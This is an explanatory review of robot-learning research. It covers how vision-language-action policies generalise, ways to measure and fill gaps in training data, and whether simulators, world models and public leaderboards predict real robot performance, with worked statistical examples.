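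Whether a robot generalises or repeats its training data affects its reliability. If it succeeds because the data contain a near match, its success with the next unfamiliar appliance will depend on whether somebody happened to film something similar. If it has learned that appliances have drawers, that drawers open and that food goes inside, it should succeed much more consistently.

Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large that it is difficult in practice to say which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". Their overall success rates are often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. This uncertainty weakens both figures, as some of the "unseen" tasks and pairings may closely resemble examples in the training data.

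The company's better evidence comes from a change of robot. It had recorded shirt folding on small, light arms but never on its pair of heavy industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts with the heavy pair in 80% of attempts, and ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms managed 80.6%. The robot also gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the operators of the light arms had usually tilted the gripper, so it was not copying their movements. This claim of novelty is easier to check than the one about the air fryer, because the company knows which of its robots it used for folding, but the task itself was not new.

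### An experiment that would settle the matter

Ai and colleagues also trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short unseen tasks. This shows that variety helps, but not why. The most varied 20% is also the most likely to contain a near match for an unseen task, so removing it would worsen the performance of both a policy that recombines skills and one that recalls similar recordings.

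A sharper version would remove data by its similarity to the test. The developers would choose perhaps ten test tasks before training and write down what counts as a close relative of each. For the air fryer, the closest recordings show any robot or person putting something into an air fryer. Further out are recordings of other air-fryer actions, then of loading drawers and baskets of any kind. The basic skills, such as pulling a handle or setting down a potato, would always stay in. The developers would then train several versions:

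1. One on all the data.
2. One without the closest recordings.
3. One without those and the other air-fryer recordings.
4. One without any loading of drawers or baskets.
5. For each reduced version, a control that lacks the same number of recordings chosen at random.

If policies mostly recall similar examples, success should collapse in the second version, while that version's control stays close to the full model. If they recombine skills, success should decline slowly and remain well above zero even in the fourth version. A result in between would also be useful, because it would show how similar a recording must be to help.

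The evaluators would run the versions in mixed order, without knowing which was which, in rooms that don't appear in the training data. Telling a true success rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 trials of each version, and each version would need more than one training run. Training a large VLA a dozen times or more is expensive, and the search for closely related examples would have to include human video, where an air fryer might appear without a label. A simulator like Ai2's avoids the labelling problem, because the program that makes each demonstration also records its task and objects. A well-funded laboratory could afford to run the experiment first in simulation and then on a smaller scale with real robots.

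## Can gaps in a dataset be found and filled before deployment?

A developer about to put a robot in a customer's kitchen can rarely afford to retrain a VLA a dozen times, but still needs to know what the finished dataset lacks.

When a task is narrow enough, measuring distances can reveal gaps in the training data. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes a low-cost arm and a green ball that can start anywhere on a patch of floor about 200 mm across. For each of 25 test positions, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest ball in the training data. The median distance was 19 mm with 12 recordings, 12 mm with 50 and 5 mm with 200, and prediction error on the test recordings fell as the distances shrank. Even with 200 recordings, five test positions lay outside the area the training balls spanned, all at the edges of the camera's view, so it was clear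 where to place the ball in further recordings.

Finding gaps in a kitchen dataset requires some measure other than millimetres, which can't express how different a glass among dirty plates is from a mug on a clear table.

### A checklist of variations

The simplest way to look for gaps is to list everything that might change. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and sort each change by what it alters for the policy. A change is visual if the opening camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven categories. The taxonomy, called ★-Gen (STAR-Gen), lists 22 axes of change within those categories.

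| Change to "put carrot on plate" | What it alters |
|---|---|
| A new camera angle | Images |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | Instruction |
| A heavier carrot that looks the same | Movement |
| The carrot in a new position | Images and movement |
| "Put the carrot in the sink" | Instruction and movement |
| A carrot of a new colour, when the instruction names the colour | Images and instruction |
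| A courgette instead of a carrot | All three |

A developer can use the list to mark which axes a dataset varies. The group used it to build a test with four base tasks and 55 variations covering 13 of the axes. Three VLAs each attempted every base task and variation five times, for 885 attempts in total, and did badly on most axes. They generally handled changes in appearance better than changes that required a new movement, although a new camera angle was an exception.

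Training the vision-language-action model OpenVLA on a much larger mixture of datasets raised its average success rate on changes that affect both images and movement from 22% to 48%. But the model did not improve significantly on the three axes where it had been weakest: camera angle, object shape, and instructions that refer to several objects.

A policy's success rate on one axis also does little to predict its rate on most others. Across the policies, success rates had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of purely visual axes, but 0.02 between axes in different categories. These figures are rough because they come from only a few policies.

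The list doesn't measure how much of each axis a dataset covers, so recordings at two table heights count the same as recordings at fifty. It also assumes short tasks with one change at a time, and none of the 22 axes covers an object that slips halfway through a task.

### A score for variety

*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAKTUAL, a method that needs no list. It turns each demonstration into a path, where every point combines the features of a camera image with the robot's state and action at that moment. It then compares the paths with a signature kernel, which describes a path's shape in increasing detail, much as a Fourier series describes a sound. The comparison does not depend on the speed of travel along the path. Similarity ranges from near 0 for very different paths to 1 for identical ones.

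For *n* demonstrations, the similarities form an *n* × *n* table, *K*. The score is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *λ* ln *λ*

where the values *λ* are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of different demonstrations.

Suppose ten recordings fall into two groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups. If each group has five recordings, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, *H* is 0.69 and the effective number is 2. If nine show a white mug and one shows a wine glass, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, *H* is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.4. The score drops when one situation dominates, so it favours an even mix, which may not be the mix the robot will meet in use.

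The program builds a subset of a given size by repeatedly adding the demonstration that raises *H* most. For the last 10% to 50% of the subset, it instead chooses demonstrations using the determinant of *K*, which favours extreme examples.

Across several simulated tasks, the correlation between a subset's entropy and the success rate of the policy trained on it was between 0.74 and 1.00. But the subsets also differed in size, and larger ones have both higher entropy and more data, so comparisons at equal size are more informative. For putting a can in a bin, the subset FAKTUAL chose beat a random one at every size. For a two-armed transport task, its small subsets did no better than random ones, or slightly worse. Sirigiri and colleagues suspect that spreading a few demonstrations widely leaves too little practice in any one situation. On real robots, a chosen subset beat the full dataset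 in three of four tasks. All these figures come from the best of 20 saved versions of each policy, which makes them look better.

### Counting the ways back

A dataset can show a box on the table and the same box in a tray without showing anyone move it from the tray to the table. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, therefore count the transitions between states, a measure they call connected behavioural coverage. They divide the recordings into segments in which one object moves from a starting state *u* to an ending state *v*. Coverage is the number of different pairs (*u*, *v*) with *u* ≠ *v* in a given number of recorded hours, so a hundred transfers from the large tray to the medium tray count once.

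In a simulated packing task, a cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays, which allows 12 transitions between these locations. Ordinary demonstrations contained three of them. The group then recorded real tasks in which one person tried to finish while another interfered, for instance by putting a packed item back on the table, and the first carried on without a reset. In simulation, a program did the interfering, and these recordings contained seven of the 12 transitions.

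The researchers trained the same VLA, π0.5, on each kind of data and tested it.

| Setting | Transitions, ordinary data | Transitions, perturbed data | Success, ordinary data | Success, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated packing | 54 | 85 | 54.7% | 69.7% |
| Real packing | 72 | 125 | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Taking LEGO models apart | 15 | 19 | 7 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

Success was higher with more transitions in every row, and the gains on real robots are large. After dropping a jar, the policy trained on perturbed data would try a different grip, while the other policy repeated the failed grasp. This supports Ye and colleagues' criticism that datasets lack examples of recovery.

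The evidence that the transition count itself predicts success is weaker, because the experiment compares only two kinds of data, which also differ in other ways. Success also didn't rise more where transitions increased more. It rose by 40 percentage points in real packing, with 74% more transitions, and by 45 points in LEGO, with 27% more. With the smallest amount of training data, the ordinary recordings did better (16.5% against 6.0%), so a wide range of recoveries may not help much until the robot has learned the basic task.

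### Tracing a failure back to a recording

Instead of measuring a dataset's variety, a developer can estimate what each recording does to the robot. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The estimate has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
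2. Let the robot attempt the task, and score each attempt *R* = 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Take one action *a*′ from an attempt, in situation *s*′, and one recorded step (*s*, *a*) from a demonstration. Estimate how much extra weight on the recorded step would change the (log) probability of *a*′. The formula is −∇log *π*(*a*′|*s*′)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*s*, *a*). The last term is the direction in which the recorded step pulls the policy's parameters, *C* (the second derivatives of the training loss) accounts for how firmly the rest of the data holds them, and the first term converts the shift into a change in the action's probability.
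4. Add up these numbers for every pairing of an action in the attempt with a step in the demonstration, divide by the length of the attempt, and multiply by *R*. Average over all the attempts.
5. Rank the demonstrations, then drop the lowest or add more like the highest from a pool of new ones.

Suppose the robot succeeds once in four attempts. One demonstration has a total influence of 0.2 on the successful attempt and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on the failures. Its score is (0.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.7)/4 = −0.4, so it mostly encourages the actions that lead to failure. Another demonstration has a total influence of 0.9 on the success and 0.1, 0.2 and 0 on the failures. It scores 0.15 and should stay in the dataset.

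In the clearest test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the robot sliding the bin, and the rest showed it picking the bin up and moving it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the cameras could not see, and sliding stopped working. The original policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. After CUPID reselected the data, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. In a second task, the robot pulled a book out sideways because the background was white, even when another book was on top. Reselection raised success from 44% to 84%. Each policy had only 25 attempts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

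Selecting the recordings by eye might well have made the bin policy worse. Methods that favour consistent demonstrations scored the pick-up strategy lower because its movements varied more.

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) use about ten good demonstrations of the target task in place of the robot's attempts. They score each recorded step by how closely the change it would make to the policy's parameters matches that of the most similar step in those ten, then average the scores over the recording. They use only the best match because a step that shows how to reach for a banana doesn't show how to let go of it. In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) give each recording or cluster of recordings a score, and add up the scores in any subset of the data to predict how well a policy trained on it would do. One way to get the scores is to train policies on many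 random subsets and fit the scores to the results. They measure each policy's prediction error on a few target demonstrations instead of running it on the robot.

| Method | What it needs from the target setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID | 25 scored attempts on a real robot, 100 in simulation | Bin: 0% to 84–88%. Book: 44% to 84% |
| Quality over Quantity | About ten good demonstrations, or scored attempts | Grasping a banana: 86.7%, against 56.7% for the best rival method |
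| DataMIL | A few demonstrations (five per task in one simulated test) | 10% better than the best rival across 50 simulated tasks |

In the banana test, 40 of the 100 recordings were failed grasps, and Lee and colleagues told the program how many good ones to keep, a number a developer would not usually know. A more realistic test used no recordings of failed grasps. From 80 recordings of a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum, the program kept the 40 most relevant to a banana, and the robot then handled the banana successfully in 93.3% of attempts.

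DataMIL chooses training data by prediction error, although a policy's error on demonstrations can fall while its error in use rises. Dass and colleagues tested this choice in simulation. In their main example, a pick-and-place task, choosing data by prediction error worked nearly as well as choosing it by success rate, and both worked far better than using all the data. Scoring the data still takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all of it.

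None of the three methods can supply what the dataset lacks. CUPID worked on the bin task only because a third of the demonstrations already showed the pick-up strategy. It also could identify sliding as a problem only after the robot had failed with the altered bin, and a developer would want to avoid such failures in a customer's home.

### Guiding the person who records

*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people find and fill gaps while they are still collecting data. A person demonstrates a task with a handheld gripper while wearing a headset. Twice a second, a computer compares the gripper's view, the headset's view and the wrist position with the most similar ones in earlier recordings. The wearer sees a score from 0 to 100 for how new each one is, and can move the objects or start from another angle before recording. The wearer can also begin in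 the middle of a task, so that later stages get varied starting points too.

For each of three tasks, volunteers collected one dataset with the system and one without. The researchers trained π0.5 on each and tested it 20 times in different rooms.

| Task | 200 recordings, unguided | 200, guided | 400, unguided | 400, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cube in a box | 40% | 65% | 70% | 100% |
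| Sorting two peppers into trays | 10% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Putting garlic in a drawer and closing it | 0% | 15% | 0% | 50% |

The gain in success was worth the roughly four seconds that the guidance added to each recording, but its cause is less clear. The guided images were only 3% to 5% more spread out by the group's own measure, which seems small next to the rise in success. Recordings that began in the middle of a task may account for much of the gain. Testing the numbers and the mid-task starts separately would show which matters.

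EgoGuide indicates whether the wearer's current scene is new, but not which scenes are missing, so a volunteer who has never thought of a wet counter won't be prompted to wet one. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes a more directed method. The developer still has to list the factors to vary, such as table height or camera position, and then estimates how performance improves as recordings that vary each one are added. The remaining budget goes to the factors with the largest predicted gains.

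### What a score cannot see

If somebody dragged a glass along the counter by its rim in one demonstration, a diversity score would rank that demonstration highly because it differs sharply from the rest. Sirigiri and colleagues acknowledge this danger but did not test it, because all their demonstrations were successful. Quality scores alone don't solve the problem, as the bin example showed. A developer probably needs people to remove harmful recordings first, then a diversity score to choose among the rest.

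Each score also misses variation in anything its description of the scene leaves out, so a high score shows only that the dataset is varied in the respects somebody chose to measure. Sirigiri and colleagues recorded one task under five lighting conditions, and FAKTUAL did not distinguish them because the image features it used barely changed with the lighting. In the packing task, the transition count tracks where each object is, so it would not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. EgoGuide would treat an unusual angle on a familiar cup as new, but it has no sensor for the cup's weight.

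### Whose homes, bodies and habits

These measures leave out, among other things, the people in and around the recordings. ★-Gen has an axis for knowing what people use objects for, but none for the kind of home, the region, or the people near the robot. A dataset could score well on every measure above and still contain no kitchen with a stove at floor level, no cupboards at wheelchair height and no hands with arthritis.

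Dataset documentation gives some idea of who recorded the data and where. DROID's developers report 50 collectors in North America, Asia and Europe, and the video collection Ego4D comes from 931 people in nine countries. Kshitiz and colleagues say that ten people recorded their data. Generalist says its recordings come from homes, warehouses and workplaces. A buyer cannot tell from these descriptions how many of the homes resemble their own. The developers may not know either. Physical Intelligence's staff had to search their data to learn whether it contained an air fryer.

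There are reasons to expect a robot to do worse in types of household that are rare in its training data. A type that supplies one recording in 500 has little effect on the policy, and households differ in habits such as where clean dishes go or whether a stranger's hands may touch the bread. The closest evidence comes from the audits of biased person detectors that Azeem and colleagues cite, but those concern detecting people, not handling their belongings.

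For robots that handle objects, published descriptions of the large datasets are too coarse to show how skewed the data are, and tests in unfamiliar rooms do not group failures by region, type of household or the bodies of the people present. There isn't yet enough evidence to show either that a million hours of video covers everyone or that it leaves particular groups with unreliable robots. Data collectors could answer a few optional questions about themselves and their homes with almost no effort, and developers could publish the totals without identifying anybody.

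### A forecast that could turn out wrong

Nearly all the evidence for these measures comes from comparing datasets after testing the robots. But a buyer needs a score that can predict, before a robot has tried anything in a home, whether it will fail there.

A fair test would start with a finished policy and perhaps 40 homes that the developer did not choose, including kinds of household that are rare in the data. Somebody would photograph each kitchen and list its objects. The developer would use the coverage score to predict the success rate in each home and publish the predictions. Independent evaluators would then make 20 attempts at the same set of tasks in each home. At five minutes each, the 800 attempts would take about 67 hours. Twenty attempts leave each home's true rate uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the evaluators would judge the predictions across all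 40 homes together.

The score would have to predict success better than two simple baselines. One is the same average success rate for every home, and the other is an experienced operator's guess from the photographs. The developer should also repeat the test with a second policy, trained on the same number of hours but a different mix of recordings, to check that the score doesn't just track the amount of data. If the homes with the lowest forecasts were also the ones where the robot failed, the developer could collect recordings in similar homes, publish a new forecast, and see whether failures there went down.

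## Do simulators and leaderboards predict real performance?

A developer may want to compare a new version of a policy with the old one every few days, and real trials are too slow for that. Evaluating OpenVLA took 100 hours of people's time for 2,500 rollouts, according to *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The start-up Pantograph needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Developers therefore run policies in simulators or check their rankings on public leaderboards. To find out whether either predicts what a robot will do, researchers need to compare them with a large set of real results.

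### RoboArena's blind comparisons

The usual reference is RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) present in *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven universities used the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table with the cameras and gripper of the DROID dataset. Each comparison went as follows:

1. A central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator did not know which policies they were.
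2. The evaluator arranged any scene they liked and wrote an instruction.
3. The evaluator ran both policies, putting the scene back as it was in between.
4. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred and explained why.

Conventional tests use a fixed set of tasks, which every laboratory tries to reproduce exactly. RoboArena requires matching conditions only within each pair of runs, so evaluators can vary the scenes as much as they like.

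Statisticians often use the Bradley-Terry model to turn preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability *θ*, and the probability that people prefer policy A to policy B is 1/(1 + *e*^(*θ*_B − *θ*_A)). Suppose evaluators prefer A to B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C two times in three (odds of 2 to 1). The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that people will prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

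This model treats all tasks alike, but some tasks are much more informative than others, so Atreya and colleagues added a difficulty for each type of task and a term for policies that are unusually good or bad at one type. In their version, policy A wins a comparison when it succeeds and policy B fails. Suppose A completes a moderate task 73% of the time and B 50%. Only A succeeds in 0.73 × 0.50, or 37%, of comparisons, and only B in 13%. On a very hard task, the same difference in ability might give success rates of 4.7% and 1.8%. Only A succeeds in about 5% of those comparisons and only B in 2%, so they give little information about ability. An algorithm estimates the difficulties and abilities together from the preferences alone.

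RoboArena ranked seven policies using 612 blind pairwise comparisons. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and the researchers ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the blind pairs agreed with this fuller ranking better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the blind pairs and the fuller ranking used the same scenes, while the conventional test used its own.

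Preferences also capture differences that progress scores miss. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same score but preferred one because it moved more swiftly or confidently. However, a buyer can't tell from a ranking how often a policy succeeds, since the best of seven policies might complete 90% of its tasks or 30%. RoboArena also uses only one kind of robot, and because evaluators choose their own tasks, it can't easily show how a single change, such as a new camera angle, affects a policy. The researchers have not tested whether a dishonest evaluator could distort the results.

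The network has been harder to run than to design. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to assess policies often did not complete their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons. One of these, from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, was competing for first place. Jungco (2026) reported in *Spirit AI, a Chinese Robotics Startup, Tops Nvidia in Physical AI Ranking* that Spirit v1.6 ranked above NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy in June 2026.

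### Physics simulators and world models

A physics simulator uses objects' shapes, masses and friction to compute how they move, and it draws what the robot's cameras would see. Attempts take little effort to run and score, and most of the work is building the scenes. Understanding Robots quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton, who says this work includes getting friction, masses and contact right, which gets harder as the simulation grows.

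Some simulation errors come from wrong assumptions about people. When Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in simulation, the simulated workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, and the company said that this small difference had "a huge impact" on its algorithms.

A world model doesn't need a hand-built scene. The evaluator gives it a photograph of the starting position, and the policy chooses an action based on that photograph. The world model then generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next action. This repeats until the task ends, and then a person or another model judges the generated video.

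The policy acts on images that the world model generates, so small errors can build up over an attempt. The model can also generate a plausible video that doesn't match the policy's command. Because its training data includes many grippers closing on cups and lifting them, it may show a cup rising even though the policy sent the gripper 2 cm to the left of the cup.

Ma and colleagues studied which faults matter most by comparing generated attempts with real ones across eight tasks, using entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. People scored each attempt from 0 to 3. A video with the right outcome but poor image quality earned 2, while a clean one with the wrong outcome earned 1. The 324,000 rollouts the paper reports are short segments, 20 to 30 per full attempt, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. The best evaluators were the models that followed the commanded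 actions faithfully over a long attempt, though they did not always produce the most realistic images.

World models can also be small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The one Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* did so for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second. They trained it on recordings of a robot doing tasks such as packing a box and routing a rope, and they report a strong correlation between policies' performance in the model and on the real robot.

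### How researchers measure agreement

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, *r*. If *x* is a policy's score in the simulator and *y* its score in reality, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are averages over the policies. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. If four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real attempts and the simulator gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, then *r* is 1, although the simulator halves every rate. Spearman's correlation, *ρ*, does the same calculation on the policies' ranks.

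The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the researcher finds the other policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any of them. The metric is the average of these gaps over all policies. Swapping two policies that are 30 points apart in real performance therefore affects it much more than swapping two that are one point apart.

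*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) reported very close agreement between policies' scores in a world model and their results on real robots. The researchers trained the model on DROID, gave it the opening images from RoboArena's comparisons, and ran eight policies inside it for 30 seconds at a time. The 4,186 rollouts took 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. At five minutes each, real ones would have taken a person about 350 hours. A vision-language model graded the video of each rollout from 0 to 5. The policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

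Partial credit helped because it separated the policy's mistakes from the world model's. If the robot picks up the right cup and the cup then vanishes from the video, the policy still gets credit for the grasp. When the group scored trials only as success or failure, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to look like a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and six other extreme places. The Pearson correlation was 0.970, slightly below the 0.989 for the ordinary images, and they take this as a sign that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. But they were still comparing the results with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, because nobody had tested the policies in a mine. If a mine tunnel changed which policy worked best, an accurate simulator's results should have correlated noticeably less with that leaderboard.

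### Underrating the best policies

A simulator's success rates can correlate closely with a benchmark's and still be off by several percentage points. In *PrimeSim* (November 2026), Davies, Ma and colleagues built a world model from 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations. They ran eight versions of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT from the same 300 starting positions in the world model and in LIBERO, a tabletop physics simulator. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with *r* = 0.99, but its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

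They also tested a simpler world model, a public video generator with further training on LIBERO recordings. Its correlation of 0.91 sounds respectable, but it did badly on the three strongest policies:

| Success in LIBERO | Success in the simpler world model | Underestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 12.0 |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 18.3 |

A developer who relied on this model would have ranked the best policy last of the three. For these three policies alone, the mean maximum rank violation is 5 points (the average of 6, 3 and 6). With 300 attempts per policy, even their order in LIBERO is uncertain, but an underestimate of 18 points is far too large to be chance. The model's errors grew with the policies' skill, so the model would be least useful to a developer choosing between good candidates.

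PrimeSim did much better, but its predictions were checked against another simulator, LIBERO. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that LIBERO is a poor guide to how strong policies cope with changed conditions, so a world model could reproduce it perfectly and still mislead a buyer. Davies and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside PrimeSim. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimates were close, at 60.1% and 71.9%. The policy could have learned to exploit the world model's mistakes, but apparently did not over this short run.

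### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves out

One weakness is the small number of policies. With only eight, a measured correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.98, by the usual approximation. For RoboWorld's 0.989, the range is about 0.94 to 0.998, so the small number matters less there.

The choice of policies matters more. Suppose a simulator's error for each policy is typically about 5 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is 20/√(20² + 5²), or 0.97. If the standard deviation is only 2.5 points, the expected correlation falls to 2.5/√(2.5² + 5²), or 0.45, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Researchers usually report correlations for policies that differ widely, but developers choosing between two recent versions of a policy are comparing similar ones. Davies and colleagues deliberately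 chose policies "of clearly different competence", with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%.

A high correlation also does not establish a policy's true success rate. RoboWorld used a leaderboard built from preferences as its reference, so its correlation of 0.989 concerns the policies' relative strength. A policy that succeeds in 70% of generated videos may not succeed in 70% of real kitchens.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates does not reveal rare failures that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a wet handle makes every policy drop what it is carrying once in 200 attempts, and the simulator has no wet handles but is otherwise accurate. Each real success rate is then 0.995 times the simulated one, so the points lie on a straight line and *r* is exactly 1. A robot that does 200 tasks a day would drop something about once a day, and the correlation would not show whether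 it was a sponge or a pan of hot oil.

Real robots often fail for reasons that nobody would think to simulate. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that could handle almost every surface but not one very high-friction carpet, and older Agility robots that sometimes shut down while crouching because a chip flexed out of position. A world model learns from recordings, so it might reproduce the carpet if somebody had filmed it, but the recordings wouldn't show the chip.

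### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A simulator can be wrong and still save work if engineers measure how wrong it is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. Their system, SureSim, runs some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. In its simplest form the estimate is

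corrected rate = average in the large simulation + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated scenes. Engineers choose 100 other scenes at random, build each one in reality and in the simulator, and run the policy in both. It succeeds in 78% of the simulated versions and 66% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. This is 2 points higher than the real trials alone would give, because the 100 scenes were slightly harder than usual in simulation.

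The margin of error depends on how often the simulator and the real robot disagree about the same scene. Suppose both versions succeed in 62 scenes and both fail in 18, while only the simulated robot succeeds in 16 and only the real one in 4. Then:

1. The difference, real minus simulated, is −1 in 16 scenes, +1 in 4 and 0 in 80. Its average is −0.12 and its variance is 0.20 − 0.12², or 0.186.
2. Dividing by the 100 pairs gives 0.00186.
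3. The 2,000 simulated runs add 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000, or 0.00008.
4. The square root of the total is 0.044, or 4.4 points, and 1.96 times that is 8.6 points.

The 95% interval is therefore 59% to 77%. The 100 real trials alone would give 66% plus or minus 9.3 points, so in this example the simulator narrows the interval only slightly. In the table, the number of disagreements varies while the three success rates stay the same.

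| Method | Scenes with different outcomes, out of 100 | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials alone | (none compared) | ±9.3 |
| Simulator that matches the robot well | 14 | ±7.2 |
| Simulator in the example | 20 | ±8.6 |
| Simulator that is almost unrelated to the robot | 40 | ±12.3 |

An engineer would do better to ignore the last simulator. Extra simulated runs help very little after the first few thousand. In the example, infinitely many would reduce the margin only from 8.6 points to 8.4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

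These margins come from an approximation that works for large samples. Badithela and colleagues use a stricter calculation that holds for any number of trials. They tested a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and had it pick up about 120 other objects, mostly toy food. Each pair covered one object, which the robot attempted from five positions, with partial credit. With real trials alone on 60 objects, the 90% interval was 0.187 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. With a version of the VLA π0, the reduction was about a fifth.

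Without the hardest starting position, the VLA succeeded more often, but the simulator could no longer predict which objects would cause trouble. The correlation between paired results was −0.05, and the method gave no benefit. This is awkward for developers of good policies, because as failures become rarer, they may depend more on details the simulator leaves out.

The guarantee also requires the real scenes to be a random sample of the ones that matter. Badithela and colleagues took most of their simulated objects from a different collection, and they say that a large set of real objects with matching computer models does not yet exist. If all 100 real scenes are in one laboratory, the corrected 68% is an estimate for that laboratory. If a rare accident doesn't happen in any of the 100, the correction doesn't account for it.

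### Public rankings in late 2026

RoboDojo, a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, Tsinghua and others, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Its public leaderboard has 30 policies. The simulated tasks cover generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and "open" tasks, which require familiar skills to reach unfamiliar goals (*RoboDojo*, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, briefly led the simulated ranking, ahead of specialised robot policies. Understanding Robots compared the scores task by task and found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised policies had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Another model might have led if the ranking had included a couple more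 tasks that needed precise movement.

Such an average can be sensitive to the mix of tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model completes 90% of attempts at knowledge tasks and 10% at precision tasks, and another completes 40% and 50%. If 19 of 42 tasks test knowledge and the rest test precision, the first model leads by 46.2% to 45.5%. Replacing one knowledge task with a precision task puts the second ahead by 45.7% to 44.3%. RoboDojo's organisers have since separated the scores of agents such as Astra from those of VLAs and world models. A buyer would still do better to look up the scores for the category closest to the job.

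Astra also did well on RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's simulated benchmark. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers did not train the model on robot data. It succeeded in 74.8% of attempts when it worked in a continuous coding session, and 66.3% when it chose the actions directly. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, but in a different evaluation.

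In the coding sessions, each success cost about $36 in computing fees. When the model chose actions directly, each success cost about $2, but each decision took 18.6 seconds on average, compared with milliseconds for specialised policies. NVIDIA says that its ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. That is useful evidence for ordinary policies, but it may not extend to a model this slow, because a simulator can pause while the model computes, but real objects keep moving.

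Artificial Analysis, the company behind the fragile-dish experiment, released its humanoid benchmark on 25 November 2026. The main test has ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1 robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could save instructions for itself, and then faced rooms with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong gives the average scores out of 100, which include partial credit:

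| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
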